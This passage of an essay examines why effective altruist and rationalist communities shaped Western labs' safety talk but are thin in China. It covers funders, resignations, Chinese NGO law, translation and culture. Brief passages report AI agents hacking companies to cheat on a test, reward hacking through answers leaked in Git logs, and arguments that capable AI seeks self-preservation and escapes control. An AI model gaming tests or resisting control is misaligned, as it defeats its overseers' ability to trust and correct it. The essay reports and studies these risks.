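Ten years later Karnofsky had built the largest funder in the field, and Amodei had left OpenAI to start Anthropic with his sister Daniela and several colleagues. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who was then effective altruism's best-known donor, led the next, of $580 million, in 2022.

The personal ties were just as close. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Dario Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Karnofsky and Daniela later married, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

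The communities started the safety talk at Anthropic to the extent that they made the company possible. Its founders had spent a decade discussing AI risk with effective altruists by the time they started it, and it is hard to see who else would have put $124 million into a new lab in 2021 out of concern about that risk. Anthropic's leaders do tend to distance themselves from the term "effective altruism", and Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with it. The 2011 call also shows that her brother had his own opinions and at first doubted the communities' main argument.

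### Staff who speak up

The communities kept supplying labs with staff, so founders and donors don't fully explain what a lab says years later. Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million by 2023. Some of it paid for courses, fellowships and programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers, and labs hired many of the graduates.

Some of these employees later resigned publicly. Smith lists Daniel Kokotajlo, a long-standing writer on LessWrong who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, and cites William Saunders and Steven Adler as similar cases. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment work with co-founder Ilya Sutskever, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril".

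Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a less straightforward case of community influence. He had worked on pretraining, the main stage of building a model, and not on safety. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports how he compared the two labs where he had worked. He thought staff at OpenAI had not really absorbed what was at stake for civilisation, while staff at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible. This is one person's impression, but the weak version would predict it, since Anthropic has much closer ties to the communities than OpenAI does.

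The backgrounds of the colleagues who backed him up are easier to trace. Evan Hubinger was a researcher at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, where he leads alignment science. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and that researchers had no reliable way to align their systems.

Hubinger and Marks kept their jobs. A researcher takes a smaller risk by voicing such views in public at a lab where senior people hold them openly than at one where nobody does.

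Employees may also have influenced what their bosses said. In July 2026, more than 1,100 people at frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two months later, within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. But several of Anthropic's co-founders had signed the letter, so the idea didn't come only from junior staff. Amodei said his reasons were that a swarm of AI agents had recently hacked several companies to cheat on a test and that recursive self-improvement seemed close.

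The communities also did not cause most of the attention that Coxon received. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared the reach of three resignation posts. All three made much the same point, but Sharma's had about a million views in two days and Leike's had 6.1 million, while Coxon's passed 100 million within days. Lichtenberg attributes the difference mainly to timing. Polls show that American opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, so by September many people were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. He also points out that a claim can spread because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true.

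OpenAI's history since late 2023 is a better test of whether a lab will keep talking about safety without community members. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman. Two of the directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruism, and both lost their seats when he returned a few days later. The following May, Leike and Sutskever left, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Altman and Brockman still went on to make their proposal for limits on superintelligence, which suggests that OpenAI's public talk did not depend on the people who had left.

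The test isn't clean, because OpenAI still employs people from these communities. But it suggests that the communities matter more for starting safety talk than for keeping it going. A company whose leaders have spent ten years describing superintelligence as a threat to humanity would find it awkward to stop.

### Outside readers

The most demanding readers of what labs write also come from these communities. After leaving OpenAI, Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grew out of it, and METR's researchers helped develop the idea of a frontier safety framework. Anthropic thanked them when it published the first one in September 2023. The communities therefore largely invented the type of document that Chinese labs mostly lack.

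Other groups, including SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, grade what the labs publish. The Future of Life Institute started in 2014 and received $10 million from Musk the following year. Its report card is one of the main sources for comparing how much Anthropic and Alibaba disclose.

Many of the labs' harshest critics also come from these communities. Campos and Schiff describe a long-running split over whether companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do more good than harm. One side thinks they take the risks more seriously than competitors such as Meta would. The other blames them for accelerating AI and doubts that their safety research makes up for it.

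This criticism affects some companies more than others. A vague safety plan from Anthropic will annoy people whom its researchers know personally and may want to hire, while a bad review on LessWrong matters much less to Alibaba. Outside critics therefore reinforce safety talk where it already exists, but probably do little to start it at a company where nobody reads them.

### Scientists, novelists and marketing

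If the communities had never existed, academic scientists might have brought the worry into the labs instead. The best candidate is Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook. AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* sets out his argument that an AI's goals may not match human values, because those values are very hard to specify. He also argues that any sufficiently capable system will act to keep existing and to acquire resources, since both help with almost any goal. An AI that makes very good decisions will then be very effective at producing outcomes people don't want, even if it is neither conscious nor malicious.

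Russell, an established AI researcher, made this case publicly in 2014, before OpenAI existed. But he was not working in isolation. Bostrom had just published a similar argument, and in 2016 Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, came to the subject later. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely. He had thought human-level AI was decades away but changed his mind as the systems improved, with little influence from either movement. Bengio signed an open letter that spring calling for a pause in AI development, as did John Hopfield, who went on to share a Nobel Prize with Hinton. The Future of Life Institute had organised the letter, so here too scientists lent their authority to a platform the communities provided. Hinton and Bengio made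 the talk much more respectable but did not start it, because by then all three labs existed and had been discussing the risk for years, at least internally.

The worry is also fairly common among researchers who have never spoken about it publicly. A 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group close to MIRI, asked machine learning researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The typical answer was 5%, or 10% when the question mentioned losing control of AI. According to Smith, the average in a later survey of thousands of researchers was between 15% and 20%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Researchers from the communities wrote the questions, which may have affected the answers. Still, if many ordinary researchers hold this view and most of their employers say nothing about it, private belief isn't enough to make a company talk, and someone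 has to consider it part of their job to raise the subject.

Science fiction reached more of the founders than any institute did, but it can't explain why only some labs talk about superintelligence. Engineers at companies that say nothing about it have also seen films like *The Terminator*. Jordan Schneider, speaking to Thompson, called his own theory about science fiction's influence "sort of a hot take", but it has some merit. Musk's SpaceX, for example, lands its rockets on ships that he named after spacecraft in Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*.

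Many critics think the warnings are marketing. A company that says its product might end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful. That claim may help a company such as Anthropic, which was preparing in September 2026 to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon denied that the fear was a stunt and wrote that, if anything, executives and senior researchers chose milder words in public than in private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that he left two months before his equity would have vested, so he also had a financial reason to stay quiet.

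The dates are a bigger problem for the marketing theory. Legg had no company when he gave his Halloween talk to 50 people. Tallinn and Amodei were arguing about bombs in 2011, a decade before Anthropic existed. Marketing may help explain why companies keep up the talk now that investors and politicians are listening, but it doesn't explain where the talk came from. If warnings of extinction were a good way to sell AI, Mistral and Alibaba would have reason to issue them too.

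## How thin are these communities in China, and why?

Effective altruists and rationalists influenced Western labs as founders, donors, employees and critics. In China, nobody from these communities is known to have founded or funded a leading lab. A few dozen people work on alignment and related problems inside the companies, but most of them probably have no tie to either movement. One established organisation, Concordia AI, does some of what outside critics do in the West. These communities are therefore largely absent from Chinese tech, as the question assumes.

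The reasons are harder to establish. Leaders of effective altruism decided in 2018 not to try to spread the movement in China, and Chinese law makes it difficult for a foreign non-profit to recruit members or pay people there. People often blame Chinese culture too, mostly on the basis of anecdotes.

### From a chat group to a few dozen jobs

Nobody has counted the members of these communities in China, so any estimate of their size rests on passing remarks and guesses.

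*Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a 2018 guide by the effective altruist careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the earliest figure: a WeChat group of around 100 Chinese-speaking members. It also mentions local meetups in Beijing, Shanghai, Hong Kong and Taipei. Hong Kong and Taipei are outside mainland China, and effective altruists work on farm animals and pandemics as well as AI, so the number of people on the mainland whose main worry was AI was probably far below 100.

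Lao Mein guessed in *AI Safety in China* (May 2023) that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety, mostly expatriates and mostly effective altruists. Fewer than ten worked on technical alignment.

Later counts are higher, but they cover different people. Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, said in a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Chinese AI*) that his organisation had found around 31 groups in China with a few published papers on AI safety. That count may include researchers who have never heard of effective altruism.

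*RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, November 2026) estimates that the main Chinese AI companies each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. If that is true of all seven main labs, they employ 35 to 70 such people in total. Zhipu reports more than ten technical safety staff, slightly above the per-company range.

AI safety work in China has probably grown a good deal since 2023, though Lao Mein may have missed company staff who never posted on a forum. Most of the growth seems to have been outside the existential-risk communities.

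### Lao Mein's complaint, and the replies

Lao Mein, who had worked at small companies in China, first wrote about the subject in April 2023, in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community*. Lao Mein concluded that Chinese effective altruists had been building a field for more than five years, "and I see no field." The country's effective altruist, rationalist and AI safety forums, which Lao Mein looked through, consisted mostly of expatriates and people living abroad, who wrote mainly in English and repeated or translated Western ideas. The only significant safety organisation was Anyuan (Concordia AI's Chinese name), which did only field-building.

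One group, CSAGI, did technical research on what happens to an AI's goals when its picture of the world changes so much that the goals no longer refer to anything. Its founder, Zhu Xiaohu, paid for everything himself because he couldn't work out how to get Western non-profit funding. Lao Mein speculated that Zhu and the Chinese effective altruists each assumed the other would have been in touch if money was needed. When someone from the group commented, another reader said that the effective altruists would be interested in funding it.

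Lao Mein thought the main problem was a shortage of people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers. The other problem was altruism. Lao Mein wrote that Chinese people tend to find it childish when an American goes to college to change the world.

In the second post, Lao Mein went further and called effective altruism "a toxic brand in China". Lao Mein wanted safety advocates to drop it and pay researchers to do open-ended technical work instead, arguing that the best way to make a field respectable is to overpay people and let them tell their friends. Colleagues who heard about AI risk said it sounded interesting and that they might switch jobs if a company working on it paid a lot, and then they went back to work. They didn't deny the risk or play it down. Lao Mein estimated that competent graduates would cost around $30,000 a year and the best ones over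 $100,000.

Lao Mein agreed that China had almost no safety community, but thought Chinese people could learn to care about AI safety without effective altruism or rationalism, and that introducing either would do harm. On this view, Chinese labs lack a well-paid safety profession, and more effective altruists would make it harder to create one. This gives the missing-community explanation less support than the lack of a safety community alone would suggest.

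One reader wrote that the first post contained "~0 evidence" and very little argument, and asked for links to Chinese newspapers or other evidence. Another suggested that Lao Mein might be living in a bubble.

A commenter who had lived in China until 2015 recognised some of what Lao Mein described but thought it was wrong to treat it as typical of such a large country. The commenter knew many young Chinese who cared about equality and altruism. *Sanlian Lifeweek*, a Chinese magazine, had recently interviewed the commenter about AI safety, and the interview had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments. A few readers then got in touch to ask about effective altruism or AI safety. This is one person's experience, but a sceptic could check it.

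Other readers had simpler explanations. One said that a team of about ten people had been doing nearly all the field-building in China for a few years and was short of money and talent. A reader of the second post attributed the lack of safety activity almost entirely to the language barrier and expected Chinese audiences to be about as receptive as Western ones. A complaint about "Orientalist" nonsense concerned Lao Mein's claim that China would never accept second place in AI, which has little to do with altruism.

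Lao Mein promised a further post on altruism in China "with a lot of citations", but the two posts from 2023 have hardly any and are best read as an engineer's impressions. Their description of the forums is first-hand and probably about right for that time. Their explanation of why the forums were so empty is much less reliable.

### Concordia AI

Concordia AI is China's closest equivalent to the organisations around Western labs, and its founder has worked at several institutions close to effective altruism.

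Tse told The Cognitive Revolution that he became interested in AI at Tsinghua University about ten years earlier, around the time DeepMind's AlphaGo program was beating the world's best Go players. Questions about how to govern AI led him to Britain, where he became a policy affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Oxford inside Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. He presented his work at DeepMind, and around 2019 he advised OpenAI on how to release GPT-2, one of its early language models. Back in Beijing, he worked with the Beijing Academy of AI on one of the first sets of AI ethics principles from a Chinese institution, and founded Concordia AI at about the same time.

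When he introduced himself, he described Concordia AI as an independent social enterprise and didn't mention effective altruism. Concordia takes part in the committees that write China's AI standards, advises government bodies, works with companies on their safety practices, and organises meetings between Chinese and foreign experts.

In 2025 Concordia AI, which has roots in the existential-risk communities, co-wrote Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI. The framework is the clearest exception to Chinese labs' silence about superintelligence safety, so Concordia AI's role in it is some of the best evidence from inside China for the missing-community explanation. But Concordia AI also helps companies develop safety frameworks, and the three Chinese companies in the AI Safety Index still had none in the summer of 2026. Unlike the laboratory, they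 have chatbot businesses to protect. Expert help seems to enable companies to write a framework without giving them a reason to want one.

The interviewer also asked whether China's AI hubs share a culture the way the Bay Area does. He said people at American labs have known each other for years and have all read Yudkowsky, whether or not they agree with him. Tse didn't name an equivalent, but he noticed that technology and policy circles are much more closely connected in Chinese cities than Silicon Valley and Washington are.

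### The newcomers of 2026

Several new projects are trying to fill the gap. alkjash names two that translate or spread rationalist writing: Thoughts Memo, which publishes on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, and Babel Translation, which announced its launch on LessWrong. alkjash also lists *Please Give Them a Chance*, a LessWrong post on China, rationalism and AI safety. Chinese media and companies also translate Western essays on AI risk without these groups' help, but they often soften or cut passages about the Communist Party, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse*.

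Not everyone expects translation to be enough. jacquesthibs gave an earlier essay the title *The Western AI safety playbook doesn't transfer to China*.

The project at aisafety-cn.com probably has the most direct route into companies. CMLKevin and Sarah Sun call it one of the largest AI safety communities in China. The students in its courses are often employees of Chinese labs. The organisers say they are on good terms with several labs and now want to place their own staff inside them.

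Those staff would look for flaws in training environments, the sets of tasks on which an AI agent practises. Chinese labs get many of these from outside vendors, and a badly built one can lead to reward hacking. Xiaomi, for example, released the environments it used for one of its MiMo models, and two thirds of them leaked information through Git logs, the records of past changes to code. An agent that finds the answer in such a log can copy it, and training then rewards the copying. The organisers worry that a model trained like this will learn habits more dangerous than copying. They also plan to publish regular reports on the failures they find.

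CMLKevin and Sun asked lab employees why the companies don't do this work themselves. Project leads want their senior researchers to work on capabilities, and most people at the labs think that slowing down development costs too much. Those are commercial reasons, and a bigger community would not remove them. But American labs face the same pressure and still employ far more safety researchers, so it can't fully explain the difference.

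The organisers describe themselves as a young team and are seeking donations. They present the audits as near-term harm reduction and say work closer to superintelligence will come later. If some labs let them in and others don't, that will help test the middle version of the missing-community explanation.

### Founders, money, staff and readers

At Western labs, the communities' influence began with founders. No founder of the seven main Chinese labs seems to have come from effective altruism or LessWrong. Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, so at least one head of a Chinese lab shares the worry, but nothing suggests that he got it from either movement.

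Chinese labs also appear to have had no backer like Jaan Tallinn, who invested in Anthropic because he feared AI. DeepSeek had its hedge fund, and Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance can fund AI research from their other businesses. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had funded several organisations for work in China by 2018, but it didn't get a board seat there as it did at OpenAI. Researchers outside the companies may not be getting much money either. EconoTimes points out that nobody publishes figures on how much support reaches independent safety researchers in China, and that general donation figures don't show this.

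China has only a few safety staff. Western fellowships and courses supplied labs with new recruits, whereas the aisafety-cn.com courses often teach people who already work at a lab. These employees may learn the same material, but they are less likely to have joined the company because of it or to resign over it.

China does have an outside reader in Concordia AI, which publishes an annual report on AI safety in the country and has tested more than 20 models for severe risks. But Concordia also advises the government and works with the companies, so it will probably criticise those companies more politely than LessWrong users criticise Anthropic. The blunter assessments come from abroad, and Chinese companies find those easier to ignore.

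### The decision not to do outreach

In the guide that mentioned the WeChat group, 80,000 Hours also said it did not want the group to grow quickly, because it thought that trying to build a broad movement in China would probably do harm. The charity's target was at least ten effective altruists worldwide who knew China well, about four of them working on AI.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, made the argument most fully. He had lived in China for almost a year, spoke basic Chinese, and had overseen a researcher who studied the country full-time. *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (Todd, 2018) gives four reasons for waiting.

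1. **Lock-in.** A message is hard to take back once it has spread. In Britain and the United States, many people still believed that 80,000 Hours mainly told graduates to earn a lot and give it away, although the charity had said many times that this usually wasn't the best option. In China, a mistake could also attract the censors. The guide added that if the authorities blacklisted an organisation, the damage would be nearly irreversible.
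2. **Translation.** The first Chinese name for effective altruism, *youxiao litazhuyi*, used a word for altruism that implies a great deal of self-sacrifice. It also sounded foreign and resembled the name of a political ideology, which the government might not like. One translation of "existential risk" was only one character away from the Chinese title of a computer game.
3. **Old material.** The movement's main introduction, *Doing Good Better*, was mostly about charity and global health, while its leaders had moved on to catastrophic risks and new technologies. A translation would have taught Chinese readers a version of effective altruism that its own leaders no longer held.
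4. **Depth.** A few committed people do more than a crowd. If somebody puts in ten times the effort and uses it ten times as well, that person has 100 times the impact.

Todd proposed starting instead with conversations between people who already knew each other. Once a country had a community of about 100, its members could start writing their own material and testing it on one another, and they should publish for a wide audience only after that. He wanted them to start afresh, as if William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Doing Good Better*, had been Chinese.

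The Chinese-speaking WeChat group already had about 100 members, but joining a chat group takes much less commitment than Todd had in mind.

Effective altruists from Germany and Switzerland agreed with Todd, based on their own experience. After publishing German translations of *Doing Good Better* and a book by the philosopher Peter Singer, they found it very hard to persuade journalists that the movement was about anything except donations and Singer's opinions, including his views on infanticide. Another reader replied that most of Todd's arguments were against publicity, not translation. Small groups wanted something to read in their own language, the reader said, and it wasn't clear that they could grow to 100 people without it. Todd answered that people who translated material also tended to publicize it.

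The advice seems to have had an effect, since one effective altruist later complained on the movement's forum that it had delayed most Chinese translation for many years. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy was advertising for people to translate material on AI safety and effective altruism into other languages, which suggests that a lot was still untranslated. Three months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies rushed to build rivals. So the movement had very little in Chinese when the founders and early staff of several of these labs were forming their views on AI.

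Todd's advice is only part of the explanation, because it applied only to effective altruism, and rationalists didn't build much in China either. In the West, concern about AI risk took about ten years to spread from the first institutes to the founding of OpenAI, so a Chinese campaign that began in 2018 might have had little influence on labs by 2023. It could also have gone wrong in the way he feared. Still, effective altruism's decision not to recruit in China can explain why it has few members there without a theory of national character.

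### What the law allows

China's law on foreign non-governmental organisations (NGOs) took effect on 1 January 2017, the year before Todd wrote. It put the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, in charge of registering them. A foreign NGO that wants an office in mainland China needs a Chinese state body to sponsor it. Without an office, it can run only temporary activities, and it needs a Chinese partner to file the plans in advance. Foreign NGOs may not raise money there, a ban that 80,000 Hours mentions, and in general they may not recruit members. Chinese people and organisations may not accept money from an unregistered foreign NGO to carry out activities for it.

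These rules affect almost every activity that built the field in the West. A foundation in California could fund a student group at Stanford with very little paperwork. To fund one in Beijing, it would need an official body to vouch for it, and officials have little to gain from vouching for a foreign movement whose name sounds like an ideology.

The law exempts exchanges between foreign and Chinese universities and scientific institutes, which fall under other rules. This may be one reason Chinese safety research is concentrated at universities while independent groups struggle.

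In September 2022 a student at NYU Shanghai, a joint Chinese-American university, started an eight-week fellowship on effective altruism. On the advice of others, the organiser was careful about its name, meeting places and emails, and kept the movement's vocabulary out of the advertising. In the last semester for which there are figures, nine of the 12 participants attended every meeting. About four took a pledge, or a trial pledge, to give away part of their income, and one was seriously considering a career in AI safety.

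The group never got official approval. The committee that oversees student clubs was friendly, but the group's ties to the Centre for Effective Altruism in Oxford, in particular, raised concern about foreign influence. The university wanted the group to meet off campus, work with professors or merge with an existing club. Students there also spend up to two semesters abroad, so organisers kept leaving. After two semesters the founder paused the group indefinitely. Some of the fellows offered to carry on, but the founder advised them to reconsider, saying that people in China have to be wary even at a university.

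The fellowship ended because approval was uncertain and a founder didn't want to expose younger students to a risk that nobody could measure, though no official had banned it. Todd's 2018 decision was similar, since he was partly trying to avoid provoking censors who had not yet acted. To that extent, the thinness of the communities is itself a result of Chinese politics, even where nobody broke a rule or received an order.

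### Is altruism the problem?

The cultural explanation is that Chinese people distrust anyone who claims to be doing good for strangers. Lao Mein put it most strongly: "We hold volunteering in contempt." On this view, people whose time was worth anything wouldn't give it away. Lao Mein thought people also saw giving to charity as naive, since many remember managing perfectly well on very little.

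Commenters offered possible reasons for this. One suggested that most Chinese families remember being duped by people who claimed to be morally superior. Another linked to an article about people's fear of helping strangers after an accident, in case the victim blames them. All of this is anecdotal, and the contempt for volunteering is weaker evidence than it seems because, as one reader pointed out, effective altruists are themselves known for being unimpressed by volunteering at a local charity.

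alkjash wrote the most thoughtful version of the cultural argument in October 2026, and labelled it "intuitions and anecdotes". The essay describes a society in which shame and "face" enforce good behaviour, people expect others to be out to get them, and strength counts for more than kindness. It also describes a nationalism that grew out of China's humiliation by foreign powers. An appeal from a foreign movement to sacrifice something for humanity would plainly have a hard time there. But alkjash left China at the age of four, and drew mainly on conversations with older immigrants and on Chinese dramas, games and web novels.

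alkjash also put a rough size on the difference: about one standard deviation from the author's own liberal, middle-class Western circle. It is only an intuition, but it is worth working out what it would mean. Suppose that a willingness to sacrifice for strangers follows a bell curve, and that effective altruism appeals only to people at least two standard deviations above the average in alkjash's circle. About one person in 44 in that circle would qualify. In China the same threshold would be three standard deviations above the average, which about one person in 740 would reach. A fairly modest difference between averages would make potential members about 17 times rarer. In a population of 1.4 billion, though, it would still leave nearly two million of them. Culture could make the movement much smaller than it would otherwise be, but it can't explain a chat group of 100.

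Some evidence points the other way. Mozi, whom 80,000 Hours calls arguably the first consequentialist philosopher, taught around 400 BCE that people should have "universal concern" for everyone. Consequentialists judge actions by their results, and most effective altruists lean that way, so Todd thought that a Chinese introduction to the movement might do better to quote Mozi than Singer. The movement's central idea therefore isn't foreign to China, though that doesn't mean it is popular there now. Mozi's school faded more than 2,000 years ago, and the Confucians became more influential, holding that people owe more to their families than to strangers.

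The Shanghai fellows are more recent evidence. They were asked to care about strangers and mostly liked it, but there were only 12 of them, they had chosen to apply, and their university has many foreign students. The evidence about altruistic friends comes from a single commenter. Neither side has a proper study of what Chinese engineers think of effective altruism, so for now the claim that altruism is toxic in China deserves little weight.

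The word "altruism" may be part of the trouble. Lao Mein said that people objected to the idea of altruism, whatever the details of the movement. But if the usual Chinese translation implies a great deal of self-sacrifice, as Todd reported, people may be rejecting something that effective altruists don't ask for, since many effective altruists are paid well and tell each other not to burn out.

Another cultural claim is about fear of AI rather than altruism. The Straits Times speculates that Beijing would respond to a rogue AI by switching it off, shutting down the internet and rounding up whoever was responsible. Tse cited a survey, taken after ChatGPT came out, in which Chinese respondents accepted that AGI might pose an existential risk but wanted it developed anyway because they thought the risk was largely controllable. He cautioned that such surveys have limited samples. If the finding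 holds up, the Chinese public is already familiar with the idea that AI could be dangerous, and a community that wanted to discuss it would have an audience, though perhaps not a very worried one.

China also has online communities like LessWrong. *First, Dig the Latrines* describes the Industrial Party, a loose group of Chinese internet users who like to rethink technology, politics and institutions from first principles. Its members recruit through *The Morning Star of Lingao*, an enormous novel by many authors in which 500 modern Chinese people travel back in time. The rationalists likewise recruited through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

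Lao Mein begged people never to translate Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story into Chinese, because readers there would find it unbearably embarrassing. A commenter replied that it had already been translated and had pretty good reviews. The Industrial Party, a Chinese community with much the same habits of mind as the rationalists, had no founder like Yudkowsky to pass on a worry about AI, so it grew up around building an industrial economy instead.

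## Did the ideas reach China without the communities?

Western arguments about superintelligence reached China years ago through books, essays and scientific meetings, with little help from effective altruists or rationalists living there. So unfamiliarity with the idea that AI might escape human control doesn't explain why Chinese labs say little about it. The absence of those communities could still explain it, but only through its effect on who works at the labs. The people in China who express the most concern about superintelligence publicly are professors, heads of state-backed institutes and policy advisers.

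### Four essays in Chinese

A researcher on a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI studied how Chinese media cover the Western debate and published the results in AI Frontiers in May 2026. The researcher collected 61 mainland sources, including news articles, WeChat posts and Zhihu threads, on four Western essays that predict superintelligence within a few years.

Two of the essays drew more than 20 Chinese articles each and probably over a million readers. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a race to superintelligence between the United States and China. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* covers the main risks of very powerful AI and possible defences. *Situational Awareness*, in which Leopold Aschenbrenner calls for an American Manhattan Project for AI, drew 13 articles. *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and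 Alexandr Wang argue that states may deter one another from building superintelligence, drew six. The last two probably had hundreds of thousands of readers.

About 85% of the sources took no position on the claims in Amodei's essay, but they were respectful. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised the essay faithfully the day after it came out and called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he is a prominent supporter of keeping advanced chips from China. Zhihu threads on the essay had nearly 280,000 views. One user compared humanity to passengers discussing where to eat while the front of their car is already over a cliff.

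Chinese writers did soften the politics. Competition between the two countries is central to all four essays, but only 43% of the sources mentioned it, usually in passing. The figure was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities". Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated almost all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singles out the Communist Party as a threat. The researcher thinks writers and editors made most of the cuts without orders, because the originals are freely available in China and some sources discussed these passages openly. The cuts were mostly to material about China, and the warnings about losing control of AI still reached Chinese readers.

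The study can't show whether anyone was persuaded. A neutral summary doesn't reveal what its writer or readers think, and a page view may be a few seconds of skimming. Some readers probably didn't come for the safety arguments, since interest in Aschenbrenner's essay revived a year later because his hedge fund was doing well. The researcher also didn't survey anyone at a lab. But it would be surprising if engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot never saw articles about AI that a million other people had read.

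State media also report the warnings. On 10 September 2026, two days after Axios reported the Anthropic researchers' warnings of extinction, Guangming Online carried a *Global Times* report on them with "Doomsday Warning" in the headline. Cowhig (2026) translates the report in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. The warnings attracted attention in China, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

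### Bostrom in Beijing

Some Chinese scientists were thinking about superintelligence long before these essays. In January 2015 Huang Tiejun, a computer scientist at Peking University, asked in a newspaper article whether people could build a "super brain". He saw no fundamental obstacle and expected such a machine to be able to improve itself. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* describes him as hopeful about the result, though he admitted it remained to be seen whether people would meet "angels or devils".

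Six years later Huang sounded more worried in a paper written with Gao Wen, a dean at the same university, and five other researchers. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) names three sources of danger: people can't interpret the models, the algorithms and hardware are unreliable, and an AGI might develop a consciousness that nobody can control. Huang, Gao and their colleagues proposed assessing an AGI's abilities, motivations and behaviour, and wanted developers to choose its motivations and give it human values. They wrote that if an AGI set off an intelligence explosion people had not prepared for, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

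Their reading list would have been familiar to San Francisco's existential-risk community. It includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; *Life 3.0* by Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, whose first author was Dario Amodei.

Gao's name gave the paper weight. He sits on several high-level advisory bodies and has briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, at a study session on AI (Sheehan, 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*).

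The paper itself is somewhat muddled. Logogram's author, who otherwise takes these scientists seriously, complains that it uses "consciousness" to mean sometimes a way of learning efficiently and sometimes a tendency to escape control. The paper also recommends evolutionary algorithms for giving an AGI human values, then a paragraph later calls this extremely difficult and says that only copying a whole human brain would work. Logogram's author had the impression that such views had never been tested in argument on LessWrong. This is a disadvantage of getting the ideas without the community. People had been having such arguments about the ideas in Bostrom's book for more than a decade before it came out, but a reader in Beijing saw only the conclusions.

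Chinese publishers have also brought out several of the main books. Huang endorsed the Chinese edition of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book on alignment. There are Chinese editions of *Life 3.0* and of *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk by Toby Ord, one of effective altruism's founders. Brian Christian's *The Alignment Problem* won a Chinese prize for imported books, according to *“The Alignment Problem” Wins Xingdu Book Award* (2024) from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Benjamin Todd's advice to hold back on translation didn't prevent this, because a publisher that thinks a book will sell can buy the rights.

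Chinese philosophers have also written about superintelligence. In *ChinAI Newsletter 14*, Ding translated a long essay on its risks by Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, and called him "the Bostrom of China". Zhao has since recommended *Artificial Superintelligence: Risks and Responses*, by Fudan University professor Yang Qingfeng, while warning that every response to the problem may fail.

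Most of these books reached China without a movement behind them, though the existential-risk communities did play some part. Bostrom, Ord and Kokotajlo all belong to those communities or have worked closely with them, and Concordia AI organised what it called the first lecture series on alignment in China, with Paul Christiano as one of the speakers.

### What senior scientists say

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023) named three Chinese signatories: Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan of Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement's list of signatories also includes Jianyi Zhang, a professor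 at a technical institute in Beijing.

All four are academics. The Western signatories listed near them include Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who run the three labs that talk most about the danger. The closest to a Chinese executive was the head of HTC's business in China, but HTC is a Taiwanese electronics company, not an AI lab. Ya-Qin Zhang had been president of Baidu, but he was a dean at Tsinghua when he signed.

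Zeng also made his case in China. In June 2023, *Global Times* printed his article *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, which called on countries to work together to guard against the dangers. He later told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction, in a speech quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

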